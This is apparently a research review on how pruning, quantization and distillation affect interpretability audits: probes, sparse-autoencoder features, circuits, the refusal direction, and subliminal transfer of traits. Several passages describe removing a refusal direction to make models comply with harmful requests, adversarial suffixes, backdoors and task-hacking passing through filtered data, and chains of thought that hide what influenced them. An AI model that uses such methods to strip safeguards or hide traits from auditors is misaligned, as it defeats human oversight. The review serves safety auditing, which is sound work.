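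This measure can miss information that a probe would find, because it scores each dimension separately. If one dimension contains a weak truth signal and a lot of noise, and another contains only the same noise, both score poorly, but a probe that subtracts one from the other separates the classes perfectly.

To protect lie detection, Fu and colleagues first removed fewer weights from layers with high separability and more from the others. Logistic regression did no better, at 77.5%. They concluded that this plan removed too many important weights from the early layers. Their final method, TPLO, uses OWL for the first ten layers. OWL is an existing rule that removes fewer weights from layers containing many weights with unusually high Wanda scores. TPLO uses separability for the remaining layers and adjusts the amounts so that half the weights are still removed overall.

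TPLO raised the strongest probe's accuracy on the pruned Llama-3.1 model from 85.6% to 87.9%, and to 88.7% when the calibration text also included material from a truthfulness benchmark. But OWL alone reached 87.8% with the ordinary calibration text, so the separability measure added only 0.1 percentage points. On Llama-2-13B, the same probe was slightly less accurate after TPLO (87.2%) than after plain Wanda (87.6%).

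## Features and circuits after quantization and pruning

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) and circuit analysis can reveal more about a model than a probe can, but their findings are not always reliable after compression. SAEs trained on the original model usually still reconstruct the compressed model's activations well, but many of their features give noisier readings. Heavy pruning can also reverse what a circuit does while leaving all of its attention heads in place.

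### Three meanings of "survive"

Researchers who ask whether a feature survives compression have measured three different things:

- whether the original SAE, left frozen, gives the feature similar readings on the same text before and after compression
- whether a new SAE trained on the compressed model contains a feature that points in nearly the same direction
- whether removing the feature changes the model's output as much as it did before

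A feature can pass one of these tests and fail another. The table shows how three simple kinds of damage should affect a feature that fires on insults.

| Effect of compression | Similar readings | Matching direction | Same effect when removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotates the activations and builds the reverse rotation into the weights | No | No | Yes, if the auditor removes the rotated direction |
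| Deletes the later weights that use the feature | Yes | Yes | No |
| Adds random noise to the activations | Not if the feature is weak | Probably | Roughly |

To keep using the feature to detect insults, an auditor needs its activations to be similar after compression. The claim that the feature causes the model to reply rudely requires its effect on the replies to stay the same.

### Feature readings after plain rounding

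Duan (2026), in *Perplexity Can Miss SAE Feature Damage Under Quantization*, rounded the weights of Gemma-2-2B and the much smaller Pythia-70M to between 8 and 4 bits. The same frozen SAE then read the original and the rounded model on identical text. For each feature, Duan calculated the correlation between the two sets of readings:

$$c_j = \frac{\operatorname{cov}(x, y)}{\sigma_x\,\sigma_y}$$

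Here x and y are feature j's readings in the original and rounded models, cov(x, y) is the average product of their differences from their averages, and σ_x and σ_y are their standard deviations. Duan counted a feature as surviving if its correlation was above 0.9, degraded if between 0.5 and 0.9, and damaged if below 0.5.

| Bits per weight | Gemma: perplexity | Gemma: surviving features | Pythia: perplexity | Pythia: surviving features |
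|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | +2.6% | 99.1% | +1.0% | 98.3% |
| 7 | −5.6% | 81.3% | +2.3% | 86.3% |
| 6 | +4.0% | 51.3% | +14.7% | 62.4% |
| 5 | +17.7% | 27.7% | +71.2% | 38.0% |
| 4 | +46.1% | 12.4% | +371.1% | 14.5% |

At 7 bits, Gemma's perplexity improved even though 18.7% of its features degraded. No feature fell below 0.5 until 5 bits, so the damage at 7 and 6 bits was partial. At 4 bits, more than half fell below 0.5.

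The survival rates depend heavily on the cut-off. At 6 bits, the median correlation in Gemma was 0.903, so about half the features survive a cut-off of 0.9. For Pythia at 6 bits, Duan reports that 80% of features survive with a cut-off of 0.8 and 44% with a cut-off of 0.95. Survival rates also depend on the layer. The Pythia figures in the table come from layer 4. At layer 2, 99.95% of features survived at 6 bits and 94.7% at 5 bits, perhaps because rounding errors had passed through fewer layers.

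The evidence that perplexity misses this damage is weaker than it looks. The improvement at 7 bits held up in five random samples of the text and under a second way of measuring perplexity. But the unrounded Gemma model had a perplexity of 458, or 46 by the second method. Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó (2026), in *How Pruning Reshapes Features*, measured 17.7 for Llama 3.2 1B, a smaller model, on text from the same collection. Gemma was evidently doing badly on this test before rounding, so a slightly better score afterwards is weak evidence about whether rounding damaged it. In Pythia, perplexity rose at every step as features degraded.

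Duan's test also covers only features that fired on more than one token in a thousand, which was 7,144 of the 16,384 in Gemma's SAE. A feature for requests about nerve agents would probably fire less often than that on the test's Wikipedia text. Correlation also ignores changes of scale. If compression halved all of a feature's activations, the correlation would still be 1, but an alarm with a fixed threshold would miss many cases.

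Above all, Duan used plain rounding with one step size for each output of a layer. Developers who release 4-bit models normally use a separate step size for each small block of weights, and often reduce the error further with methods such as GPTQ or AWQ. Few would release a model whose perplexity had risen by 46%, so 12.4% is not a reliable estimate of the survival rate for 4-bit models in general.

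### Why weak features blur first

A feature's peak activation in the original model was the best single predictor of whether it would survive. At 6 bits, 5% of Gemma's features in the lowest quarter by peak activation survived, compared with 92% in the highest quarter. In Pythia, the figures were 13% and 96%.

A simple model explains most of this. Suppose a feature is either silent or fires at strength a, that it fires on a share f of the tokens, and that rounding adds random noise of typical size s whenever it fires. The correlation is then

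$$c = \frac{1}{\sqrt{1 + \dfrac{s^2}{a^2(1-f)}}}$$

With noise of size 1, a rare feature that fires at strength 5 has a correlation of about 0.98 and survives, while one that fires at strength 1.5 has a correlation of about 0.83 and counts as degraded. A rare feature's correlation falls below 0.9 when the noise reaches about half the feature's firing strength.

The formula also predicts that frequently firing features will look more fragile. If the feature with strength 5 fired on 95% of tokens, its correlation would be only about 0.75. Correlation measures how well the readings track changes, and a feature that is nearly always on has few changes to track. Duan found that frequent features survived less often, but some of that pattern may come from the choice of measure rather than from changes inside the model.

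The damage depends heavily on signal strength, so an auditor can predict it before compressing the model. Duan used four statistics from the original model, including peak activation and firing rate, to predict which features would survive at 6 bits, with an AUC of 0.97 for Gemma and 0.92 for Pythia.

Pruning damaged mostly the same features as rounding. To raise perplexity about as much as 6-bit rounding did, Duan removed the smallest 16% to 18% of weights. The sets of features that failed under each method had a Jaccard overlap of 0.79 in Gemma and 0.86 in Pythia. If the two methods had damaged features independently, the overlaps would have been about 0.37 and 0.24.

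### Good reconstruction in a broken model

Most studies of old SAEs on compressed models measure reconstruction instead of individual features. The usual score is the fraction of variance unexplained:

$$\text{FVU} = \frac{\sum_t \lVert x_t - \hat{x}_t\rVert^2}{\sum_t \lVert x_t - \bar{x}\rVert^2}$$

Here x_t is the activation on token t, x̂_t is the SAE's reconstruction of it, and x̄ is the average activation. A score of 0 means the reconstruction is exact.

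The most encouraging evidence for auditors comes from widely used quantizers. *Understanding the effects of compression on model performance and interpretability*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, ran frozen SAEs on two Gemma 3 models quantized with the bitsandbytes library. At 4 bits, the FVU rose from 0.0035 to 0.0038 in the 4-billion-weight model and from 0.0042 to 0.0044 in the 12-billion-weight model. It rose this little even though quantization had moved the activations by 1.1 to 1.9 times the SAE's normal reconstruction error.

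But the FVU compares the SAE's reconstruction with the compressed model's activation, not the original model's. If noise makes the SAE use a slightly different set of features that still add up to the new activation, the FVU stays low. A flat FVU is therefore compatible with the blurred features that Duan found.

An SAE can have a low FVU on a model that no longer works. Borobia and colleagues used Wanda to remove half of Gemma 3 1B's weights, then applied an SAE that Google had trained on the original model. The FVU rose only from 0.011 to 0.024, but the model's perplexity rose from 64 to about 34,000, which made it unusable. The researchers conclude that people can keep using existing SAEs on models pruned this way, but auditors would not need to interpret a model this damaged.

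New SAEs show the same thing more clearly. When Borobia and colleagues trained SAEs on the Wanda-pruned models, the activations became easier to reconstruct as they removed more weights. FVU fell from 0.367 with no weights removed to 0.241 at 60%, even though the model's ability to predict text had collapsed by then, with perplexity above 110,000.

Outliers may explain why the scores for Google's SAE were so low. Suppose one dimension of the activation has a standard deviation 300 times that of each of 1,000 others. It then accounts for about 99% of the variance, so an SAE that reproduced only that dimension would have an FVU of 0.011. Borobia and colleagues also trained their own SAEs, which first put all dimensions on the same scale. On the original model, these SAEs had an FVU more than 30 times that of Google's SAE. A few huge dimensions dominating the raw variance would produce such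 a gap, but the SAEs also differ in other ways.

Even on uncompressed models, two SAEs with the same reconstruction error (FVU) can differ in what a probe could read from their output. Deshpande (2026), in *Decoder-Preserving Sparse Autoencoders*, compared GPT-2 SAEs that had equal FVU. Those also trained to preserve linearly readable information distorted it 10.6% to 11.4% less than the others.

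### When a new SAE is no better than the old one

Gupte and colleagues' pruning study is more useful for an auditor because the compressed model still worked. They also removed half the weights with Wanda, this time from Gemma-2-2B, but the pruned model's loss on their test text was 3.125, a perplexity of about 23. They compared the original SAEs with new ones trained on the pruned model. The table shows the share of variance the SAEs explained at layer 12; higher is better.

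| Activations from | Original SAE | New SAE |
|---|---|---|
| Attention layer | 0.802 | 0.859 |
| MLP layer | 0.631 | 0.750 |
| Main stream between layers | 0.867 | 0.883 |

As expected, the new SAEs reconstructed the activations better, though only slightly for activations between layers. They were not clearly better for interpretation. One test uses an SAE's features to change a single fact, such as the country a city is in, and checks whether related facts, such as the city's language, stay the same. For activations between layers, the original SAE averaged about 0.70 over six such facts and the new one 0.67. For the MLP layer, the original averaged 0.61 and the new one 0.36.

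The MLP result needs some caution because the set-up apparently differed between comparisons. With no SAE attached, the pruned model should have the same loss in every comparison, but its loss is 5.056 in the original SAE's column and 3.125 in the others. The new SAEs may also have been trained less thoroughly than the originals. If so, a poor result from a new SAE does not show that the pruned model has become harder to read.

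Gupte and colleagues suggest pruning the old SAE as well, as a shortcut. When they removed a quarter of its weights, the share of variance it explained changed by at most 0.01. Pruning makes the SAE smaller, but an auditor who only wants a usable tool can keep the old one unchanged.

### Matching features and the random seed

Borobia and colleagues trained one SAE on each original model and another on each pruned version to compare their features. They counted two features as a match if each was the other's nearest neighbour and the cosine similarity between their directions was at least 0.7. At 30% pruning with Wanda, 67% of the features in Gemma 3 1B and 79% of those in Gemma 2 2B had a match.

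SAEs depend heavily on their random starting values. When Borobia and colleagues trained two SAEs on the same model from different random seeds, only 1% to 4% of the features matched. They treat this as a floor and argue that match rates of 50% to 80% between original and pruned models must be real because they are so far above it.

A pruned model cannot resemble the original more closely than the original resembles itself. If two SAEs for one unchanged model share only 3% of their features, much of the 67% match with a pruned model must come from something other than the model. The likely cause is a shared starting point, since Borobia and colleagues used seed 0 as the reference for all comparisons between models. This seems to mean that both SAEs began with identical random directions and drifted only partly apart.

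The two SAEs shared a random start, which could also produce the paper's most surprising finding, that rare features survive pruning much better than common ones. In Gemma 3 1B with half its weights removed, 65% of the rarest fifth of features had a match, compared with 0.6% of the most common fifth. This kind of SAE adjusts a feature's direction mainly on tokens where the feature fires, so a rare feature gets fewer adjustments and stays closer to its random start. With a perplexity of 34,000, the pruned model is unlikely to have kept most of its specialised features intact.

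Training the second SAE from a different seed would resolve this question. Until then, comparisons between pruning methods are more reliable than the absolute rates, because the same bias affects both methods. In Gemma 2 2B, 79% of features still had a match after 30% pruning with Wanda, compared with 21% after magnitude pruning. Wanda also raised that model's perplexity less. In Gemma 3 1B, Wanda preserved more matches (67% against 52%) but raised perplexity to 822, compared with 333 for magnitude pruning.

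### What happens when researchers remove a feature

Borobia and colleagues also tested whether the features with the closest matches mattered more to the model's output. They set each of the 100 best-matched and 100 worst-matched features to zero and measured how much the next-token probabilities changed. In the original Gemma 3 1B, the average KL divergence was 0.695 for the best-matched features and 0.696 for the worst. The two groups differed by at most 1.2% in every model. They conclude that a feature's geometric survival does not predict whether it matters.

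The experiment can't support that conclusion, though it may be right. The experiment removed a feature by replacing the whole activation with the SAE's reconstruction minus that feature. It then compared the result with the untouched model, so the divergence includes all the reconstruction error. Gemma 3's SAE left over a third of the variance unexplained and had 9,216 features, of which only 64 were active at a time. Most of the 0.695 divergence probably came from the reconstruction error, which would be the same whichever feature was removed. A better test would subtract one feature from the real activation and leave everything else unchanged.

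Almost no work has tested whether an SAE feature plays the same causal role after compression, though this question matters most for causal claims. The best evidence on it comes from studies of circuits.

### Circuits that stay in place and stop working

In *Mechanistic Failure Modes of Weight Pruning in Transformer Language Models*, Faumi and Sumanathilaka (2026) pruned GPT-2 and examined the circuit for continuing "John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Earlier researchers had traced this circuit to 26 attention heads, including name-mover heads, which attend to the right name and copy it to the output. A model that could not tell the two names apart would prefer the right one half the time.

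| Version of GPT-2 | Right name preferred | Logit gap in favour of right name | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 94.8% | 2.94 | 11.5 |
| Half the heads removed, by size | 45.7% | −0.20 | 41.2 |
| 30% of heads removed at random | 36.4% | −0.71 | 140.1 |
| 30% of MLP neurons removed, by size | 17.7% | −2.48 | 74.6 |
| 70% of MLP neurons removed, by size | 42.2% | −0.69 | 18,934 |

Removing half the heads deleted the parts of the circuit that write to the output, and the model then chose between the names at chance. Removing 30% of the neurons left all 26 heads in place, so an auditor who checked only that the heads were present would have reported an intact circuit. But the model now strongly preferred the wrong name. The name-mover heads still copied whichever name they attended to, but they attended to the wrong one. One of them put 65% of its attention on "John" and 5% on "Mary".

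It is unclear why the heads began attending to the wrong name. Faumi and Sumanathilaka attribute this to the loss of the largest neurons, which they think helped the heads locate the right name. But this contradicts their description of the method, which they say removes the neurons with the smallest weights.

Perplexity was a poor way to rank the models. The model with the reversed circuit had lower perplexity than the one with 30% of its heads removed at random, but did far worse on the task. Accuracy on the task could also mislead, because it rose from 17.7% to 42.2% as removing more neurons brought the model closer to pure guessing. However, all four models were badly damaged. Even the best-preserved had more than three times the original's perplexity, and a simple test of the task would have revealed the damage in each. The experiment proves that a circuit can reverse without losing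 any of its heads, but not that this happens in compressed models good enough to release.

For milder damage, the main complication is that other parts of the model compensate. In GPT-2 XL, a larger version of the same model, Gupta and colleagues switched off the ten heads that contributed most to the right name. The rest of the network made up for 0.97 logits of the loss. Just over half of that came from other heads and MLP layers contributing more, and about a third from copy-suppression heads suppressing less. An auditor who removes a head to measure its importance will therefore underestimate that importance, even in an uncompressed model. If removing the head has a larger effect after compression, compression may have weakened its backups and left the head itself unchanged.

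Copy-suppression heads can compensate for damage only by as much as they normally reduce the correct name's lead. Gupta and colleagues found that this reduction is about 1.1 logits in Pythia-410M and about 0.2 in Pythia-12B, which partly explains why compensation masks less of the damage in larger models.

It isn't settled whether pruning or quantization harms circuits more. *Mechanistically Interpreting Compression in Vision-Language Models* reports that in models that process both images and text, pruning mostly kept the structure of circuits but rotated and weakened their features. Quantization changed the circuits more but left the surviving features better aligned with those of the original model.

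### Counting neurons

Singh and Sajjad (2025), in *Interpreting the Effects of Quantization on LLMs*, studied individual neurons in six models after 8-bit and 4-bit quantization with bitsandbytes. They counted a neuron as dead if its output stayed at or close to zero on every example. In the first layer of OPT-6.7B, 23.35% of neurons were dead before quantization and 23.43% at 4 bits. The other models changed just as little.

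Singh and Sajjad also counted salient neurons, which contribute at least 80% as much to an answer as the strongest neuron does. At 4 bits, the count rose from 966 to 1,104 in Phi-2 and from 1,280 to 1,393 in Llama-2-7B, but fell from 1,487 to 1,113 in Mistral-7B. The number of neuron pairs that duplicated each other fell in Phi-2 and rose slightly in Llama-2-7B. They see no drastic change that should discourage people from using quantization.

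The counts are weak evidence for an auditor in either direction, because they don't show whether the neurons are the same ones. Two models could each have 1,000 salient neurons and share none of them. A model's behaviour can also change while its counts stay steady. The share of dead neurons in Phi-2 was practically the same at 8 bits as in the original, but accuracy on film reviews fell by 17%.

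### The refusal direction

Some findings about a model's internals concern a single activation direction that controls an important behaviour, such as refusal. Researchers find the refusal direction by subtracting the model's average activation on harmless instructions from its average on harmful ones. Removing this direction makes a chat model comply with harmful requests, and adding it makes the model refuse harmless ones.

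Chhabra and Khalili (2025), in *Towards Understanding and Improving Refusal in Compressed Models via Mechanistic Interpretability*, searched again for the refusal direction in compressed versions of Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B. In every version, they found a single direction that still controlled refusal in both ways. Compression had not made refusal harder to locate, so readability was good.

The refusal direction carried over less consistently. The search considers every layer and several token positions at the end of the prompt, then picks the direction that best controls refusal. The table gives the cosine similarity between the new direction and the original.

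| Model and method | Cosine | Same layer and token position |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2, LLM.int8() | 0.996 | Yes |
| Llama-2, AWQ | 0.996 | Yes |
| Llama-2, Wanda with ordinary instructions | 0.539 | No |
| Llama-2, Wanda with harmful instructions | 0.351 | No |
| Llama-2, magnitude pruning | 0.337 | No |
| Llama-3, LLM.int8() | 0.990 | Yes |
| Llama-3, AWQ | 0.994 | Yes |
| Llama-3, Wanda with ordinary instructions | 0.902 | Yes |
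| Llama-3, Wanda with harmful instructions | 0.732 | No |

Chhabra and Khalili conclude that pruning changes the refusal direction drastically and that this explains why pruned models are less safe than quantized ones. But all the low cosine similarities with the original direction come from models where the search selected a different layer or token position. Directions from different layers or positions can differ even within one model. In the only pruned model where both stayed the same, the cosine similarity was 0.902, an angle of about 26°. A fair comparison would use the same layer and token position in both models.

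The cosine is also only loosely related to safety. Two pruned versions of Llama-2 had nearly the same cosine, 0.351 and 0.337, but one complied with 17% of plainly worded harmful requests, close to the original model's 16%, and the other complied with 60%. In Llama-3, adversarial suffixes, which are strings of text designed to break a model's safeguards, worked 13% of the time on the version whose direction had moved less and 4% of the time on the other.

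The original model's refusal direction also seems to retain some of its effect in the pruned models. Chhabra and Khalili edited one layer of each pruned model to write more strongly along that direction, and attacks then succeeded less often in most of their tests. In the Llama-2 version pruned with ordinary instructions, the success rate of adversarial suffixes fell by 41%.

The near-perfect cosines for quantization may not hold at 4 bits, because Chhabra and Khalili give a compression rate of 50% for every method, which for 16-bit models would mean 8 bits a weight. The result also covers only weights. Xu, Kumarappan and Zhou, in *The Channel Geometry of Refusal*, quantized the attention cache of eleven models to low precision and found sudden losses of refusal that perplexity did not reveal. Mistral-7B lost 15.2% of its refusals while its perplexity rose by only 3%. The losses depended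 on whether the dimensions that carry refusal overlapped with the outliers.

### Why probes can hold up while features blur

Frozen probes on quantized models typically lost only 0.002 to 0.006 in AUC, while Duan found that rounding could degrade a large share of SAE features. The results differ partly because the probe tests used better quantizers than plain rounding, but the same amount of noise can also produce both results.

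Suppose quantization adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.3 along every direction. If a weak feature's readings had a standard deviation of 0.5 before quantization, its new readings have a correlation of 0.86 with the old ones, so the feature counts as degraded. The same noise has little effect on a probe for harmful requests whose average scores for harmful and harmless prompts are 3 apart, with a standard deviation of 1 within each class. If the scores in each class follow a bell curve, the noise raises that standard deviation to 1.04 and lowers the AUC from 0.983 to 0.979.

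The probe does better because an auditor fits it to a strong signal, while an SAE's dictionary contains thousands of weak ones. AUC is also less sensitive than correlation, which falls whenever the readings change, even if harmful prompts still score above harmless ones. Many SAEs are even more sensitive to small shifts because they set a feature to zero when its reading is below a threshold. If the threshold is 2, a shift of 0.2 can change a reading of 2.1 to zero.

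An auditor can trust a strong, well-separated probe on a quantized model more than a conclusion that depends on a weak feature. Conclusions that depend on many features at once are riskier still. If each of ten features were read correctly 95% of the time, and their errors were independent, all ten would be right only about 60% of the time. *Saying, Not Knowing* (2026) proposes a similar explanation for why small, heavily quantized models still write rare words that they can no longer define. A model may need only one blurred feature to produce the word, but it must combine many to define it. The paper did not test this by examining the models' internals.

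## Distilled models and models trained to reason briefly

An auditor of a quantized or pruned model can check how far each finding about the original has shifted. A distilled student is a new network, and its attention heads developed their roles during its own training. If a head in the teacher's eighth layer copies a number, the student may have a head elsewhere that does this, a head that does this along with something else, or no such head. Findings about the teacher are therefore only hypotheses for the auditor to test on the student.

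Some distilled models keep more of their teacher than others. Minitron, a 4-billion-weight student of Llama-3.1-8B, began as 16 of its teacher's 32 layers before its developers trained it on 94 billion tokens. Models trained to reason briefly are even closer to the original model, since they usually keep every layer. But their training changes the written reasoning, which auditors often read.

### One circuit before and after distillation

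Haskins and Adams looked for the number-sequence circuit in both GPT-2 and its student DistilGPT2, using the same ablation rule for each. They then traced the connections with path patching, which replaces only the signal passing from one component to another. They inferred each attention head's function from the tokens it attended to and checked their interpretation with activation patching and probes.

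The table shows how much of each model's preference for the right number disappeared when they ablated the main head for each job.

| Job of the attention head | GPT-2 | DistilGPT2 |
|---|---|---|
| Noticing repeated items | 28% | No such head |
| Detecting the numbers | 33% | 88% |
| Moving them to the final token | 42% | 73% |
| Working out the next number | 35% | 78% |

The student, DistilGPT2, also merged components. GPT-2 computes the next number in two neighbouring MLP layers, and one MLP layer in DistilGPT2 resembles both. Another of GPT-2's MLP layers makes the model more likely to repeat the last number instead of continuing the series. DistilGPT2 has no close counterpart to that layer, which probably helps it predict the next number.

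Haskins and Adams conclude that the student relies more heavily on fewer components. The percentages overstate this, because the student starts with a smaller preference for the right number (a logit difference of 3.75, against 6.12 in the teacher). Ablating the head that moves the numbers removes nearly the same amount from both models, about 2.5 logits in GPT-2, the teacher, and 2.7 in DistilGPT2, the student. For the other two shared jobs, the student does lose more, 3.3 logits against 2.0 and 2.9 against 2.1. Losing the head that moves the numbers still brings the student much closer to failing, because it has only about 1.0 logit of preference left, while GPT-2 has 3.6.

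They repeated parts of the study on BERT and DistilBERT, and on Llama-3.1-8B and Minitron. Ablating a single component reduced the teachers' performance on the number task by an average of 3.1% (GPT-2), 6.3% (BERT) and 0.8% (Llama), and the students' by 12.2%, 16.9% and 2.2%. The students' drops were about 4, 2.7 and 2.6 times as large as their teachers'. Each student has half its teacher's layers, so sharing the same work among half as many components would by itself double the average drop. Given the wide confidence intervals, halving the layers could explain most of the increase in the BERT and Llama pairs.

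Matching components by their activations can be misleading. An MLP layer in BERT and one in DistilBERT had very similar activations, with a cosine similarity of 0.93. But ablating the BERT layer reduced that model's performance by 77%, while ablating the DistilBERT layer reduced its model's performance by only 5%.

### Scoring how closely a student follows its teacher

Comparing circuits by hand takes too long for large models, so Haskins and Adams propose an alignment score. It pairs each of the teacher's heads and MLP layers with the most similar one in the student and averages over all the pairs, M:

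$$A = \frac{1}{|M|}\sum_{(c_T,\,c_S)\in M} S(c_T,c_S)\,\big(1-|I_T(c_T)-I_S(c_S)|\big)$$

S is the similarity between the two components' activations. I is a component's influence, which is the damage from ablating it divided by the largest damage from ablating any component in the same model. A pair with similarity 0.9 and influences of 1.0 and 0.6 contributes 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54.

On the number task, the Llama pair scored 0.98, the GPT-2 pair 0.95 and the BERT pair 0.89. Even GPT-2 and DistilBERT, which are not teacher and student and do not process text in the same direction, scored 0.77.

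Scores run high because the formula averages over every component, and most components hardly matter for a given task. GPT-2 has 144 heads and 12 MLP layers. Suppose that ten of these perform the whole task, that the student's matching components contribute nothing to it, and that the other 146 pairs agree perfectly. If all the activations are alike, the score is still 146/156, or 0.94. A student could therefore replace the whole circuit and still score about as high as DistilGPT2. An auditor would learn more by averaging over only the influential components.

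Dividing by the largest damage also hides a student's heavier reliance on the ablated parts. If every ablation hurts the student twice as much as the teacher, the two models still have identical influences. Haskins and Adams recommend reporting the average ablation damage next to the score, which deals with this problem but not the other one.

### Easier to read, or only different?

A circuit with fewer parts should be easier to describe, and some of the evidence supports this. In DistilGPT2, the head that computes the next number in a sequence has that number among its top five tokens in 97% of examples, and the last number given in only 4%. For the equivalent head in GPT-2, the figures are 87% and 59%, so DistilGPT2's head is more specialized. DistilGPT2 also seems to have fewer backup heads, which compensate when another head is removed, so ablation results should be more accurate.

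Other evidence suggests that distillation makes models harder to audit. DistilBERT's number-detecting head also seems to encode nearby words, while BERT's is more specialised. Haskins and Adams found DistilBERT's components noisier than BERT's in general.

More importantly, the students are often worse at the task. DistilGPT2 cannot reliably complete "John gave a drink to" with "Mary", with an average logit difference of −0.29 against GPT-2's 3.26. It also fails to continue a number series written in words instead of digits. A small circuit that works only on digits may be a fragment of the teacher's method rather than a tidier version of it. On present evidence, DistilGPT2 is somewhat easier to read on one task if someone analyses it from scratch, but there is not enough evidence to assume that this holds for students in general.

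### Training a student to keep the teacher's circuit

Developers could instead train the student to keep the mechanism that an auditor has already examined. Wadhwa, Amir and Wallace (2025), in *Circuit Distillation*, tried this with an 8-billion-weight Llama 3 teacher and students of 1 and 3 billion weights. They added a second term to the usual training loss:

$$L = L_{\text{task}} + \lambda \sum_{c}\big(1-\text{CKA}_c\big)$$

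Centred kernel alignment (CKA) compares a student head with a teacher head on a batch of prompts. It measures how similar one head's activations are for each pair of prompts, does the same for the other head, and scores how well the two sets of similarities agree, from 0 to 1. The heads can have different widths, and rotating either head's activations does not change the score.

One task was to track which object is in which box. The 3-billion-weight student got 72% right before training, 78% after ordinary distillation and 82% after circuit distillation, compared with 85% for the teacher. Only about 11% of the student's heads could change during training. On stories that test whether a model can follow a character's false belief, circuit distillation reached 65%, ordinary distillation 63% and the teacher 76%. Pairing the heads at random made the students worse than before training.

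Higher accuracy doesn't prove that the mechanism moved across, so Wadhwa and colleagues checked this on the smaller student:

| Box task, 1-billion-weight student | Before training | Ordinary loss, same heads | Circuit distillation |
|---|---|---|---|
| CKA between paired heads | 0.37 | 0.41 | 0.71 |
| Attention on the right object | 0.37 | 0.44 | 0.56 |
| Correlation of the paired heads' causal importance | 0.18 | 0.27 | 0.55 |

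The training loss directly rewards a high CKA, so the other two rows are better evidence of transfer. They show that it is real but partial. A correlation of 0.55 is low enough that many heads could matter in the teacher but not in the student.

Wadhwa and colleagues pair heads in the student and teacher by comparing the impact of ablating each one. They measure both impacts against the student's starting accuracy, which cancels out in the comparison, so they end up pairing heads whose removal leaves the two models equally accurate. The rule is crude because it can match a minor head in a weak student with a crucial head in a strong teacher. It worked better than matching whole layers, but a better rule might transfer more.

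The method requires a known circuit, and auditors have one for only a few narrow tasks. CKA also ignores rotation, so a student's circuit can match its teacher's perfectly by that measure even if every frozen probe trained on the teacher fails on the student.

### Traits that pass through clean data

Developers often distil a model by training the student on text the teacher wrote, so an auditor who can't rely on the teacher's circuits might inspect that text instead. But a student can pick up a trait from text that shows no sign of it.

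Alex Cloud and colleagues described this effect, subliminal learning, in 2025. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) sets out the procedure. Researchers instruct a teacher model to love cats, then have it continue lists of three-digit numbers. They discard any output that contains anything except numbers and train a fresh copy of the same model on the rest, without the instruction. When asked for its favourite animal, this student names cats more often than it did before training.

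The trait may pass to the student because both models start from the same weights. Fine-tuning that gives the teacher a trait shifts its weights, which slightly changes everything it writes, including numbers. A student with the same starting weights can imitate those numbers by making a similar shift. Cloud and colleagues proved that a small training step on the teacher's outputs moves such a student's weights towards the teacher's or at right angles to that direction, but not away.

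Researchers disagree about how fragile the effect is. Nief and colleagues found it in Qwen2.5-7B when they trained a small set of extra weights (LoRA), but it disappeared when they trained all the weights. It also depended on the system prompt, the standing instruction placed before a conversation. In one test, the original model named wolves 8.9% of the time. The student named them 50.4% of the time with the system prompt used in training and 12.9% of the time without a system prompt. An auditor who tested the student without that prompt would have missed most of the trait.

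*Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) shows that the effect is more than a LoRA artefact. A preference for an animal passed between copies of Pythia-160M even when the researchers trained all the weights. It also passed between models with different starting weights, training data or designs, though much more weakly. The table counts a run as a transfer if the student's preference was stronger than every control student's.

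| Teacher and student | Runs with transfer | Median rise in those runs (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Same starting weights, data in a different order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different starting weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 |
| Pythia and OLMo, a different design | 14% | 2.5 |

The strongest transfers between different Pythia models often came after long training that also damaged the student's language ability, and a developer would probably notice that damage. For students trained on text, using a teacher from another family therefore lowers the risk considerably but does not remove it.

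That advantage mostly disappears when the student learns from the teacher's probabilities instead of its text. Tang and colleagues had students write their own continuations of ordinary documents and learn from the teacher's probabilities for each token, which is close to how DeepSeek distilled V4. A preference for bears passed from teacher to student in 26 of 30 pairs of different models. This transfer is easier to explain, because the teacher's probabilities include one for "bear" at every position, even if the word never appears. When they removed animal names from the loss, transfer fell sharply, though some remained between copies of the same model.

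The effect can extend beyond harmless traits such as a fondness for bears. *Beyond Owls* (2026) reports that a backdoor and a tendency to hack tasks also transferred, although these transfers depended on the exact set-up.

### What an inspection of the training data can miss

Filtering out suspicious content doesn't reliably stop a teacher model from passing its preferences to a student. In *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (2026), teachers paraphrased ordinary text, and strict checks confirmed that the paraphrases kept its meaning. After training on the paraphrases, students' preference for dolphins rose by 19.1 points when the text was unrelated to dolphins and by 18.1 points when it contradicted the preference.

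An auditor could instead look for the training examples that pushed the model towards a behaviour, even if their content seems unrelated to it. Weckbecker, Jena and colleagues (2026), in *Can Data Attribution Filter Out Subliminal Learning?*, tested methods that compare the change each example makes to the weights with the change that would strengthen a given trait. When the trait was a preference for dogs in a Qwen model, training on only the top-ranked 10% of tokens reproduced the full effect. The ranking worked less well for elephants in the same model, and ranking whole examples hardly worked for most animals in a 7-billion-weight OLMo model. These methods also require the auditor to know which trait to look for. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) reports a method that finds and blocks such traits without that knowledge, in data from one Qwen model.

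Whether an audit finds a trait may depend on where in the student the trait ends up. Madl (2026), in *Channel Location Constrains the Auditability of Subliminal Learning*, removed a brand name from the training loss, but the student's probability for that name still rose to 0.40 on average because related words carried the preference. An auditor can detect this kind of trait by scanning for tokens whose probability has risen abnormally. A habit of agreeing with users' false statements also passed from teacher to student, at about 63% of its original strength. Four audits missed this habit, which depends on the conversation and has no single word to scan for.

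Clean training data is therefore weak evidence that a student is free of its teacher's traits. Auditors can learn more by finding out which model produced the data and testing that model directly, though this is also imperfect. In one comparison by Tang and colleagues, teachers trained on first-person statements had a stronger preference than other teachers but passed on less of it.

### Whether distilled models report what influenced them

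Reasoning models write out a chain of thought before they answer, and an auditor can read it for signs of bias or deception. Developers make small reasoning models by training them on chains written by large ones. The small model learns to explain its answers in the large model's style, but it may not learn the computation that those explanations describe.

The biasing-feature test, which plants a hint in the prompt, also works on chains of thought. In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) ran a version of it on 12 open models and counted only the cases in which the hint had changed the answer, so a model doesn't score worse just for being easy to sway. The share of chains that acknowledged the hint ranged from 39.7% to 89.9%. Training method and model family predicted this share better than model size did.

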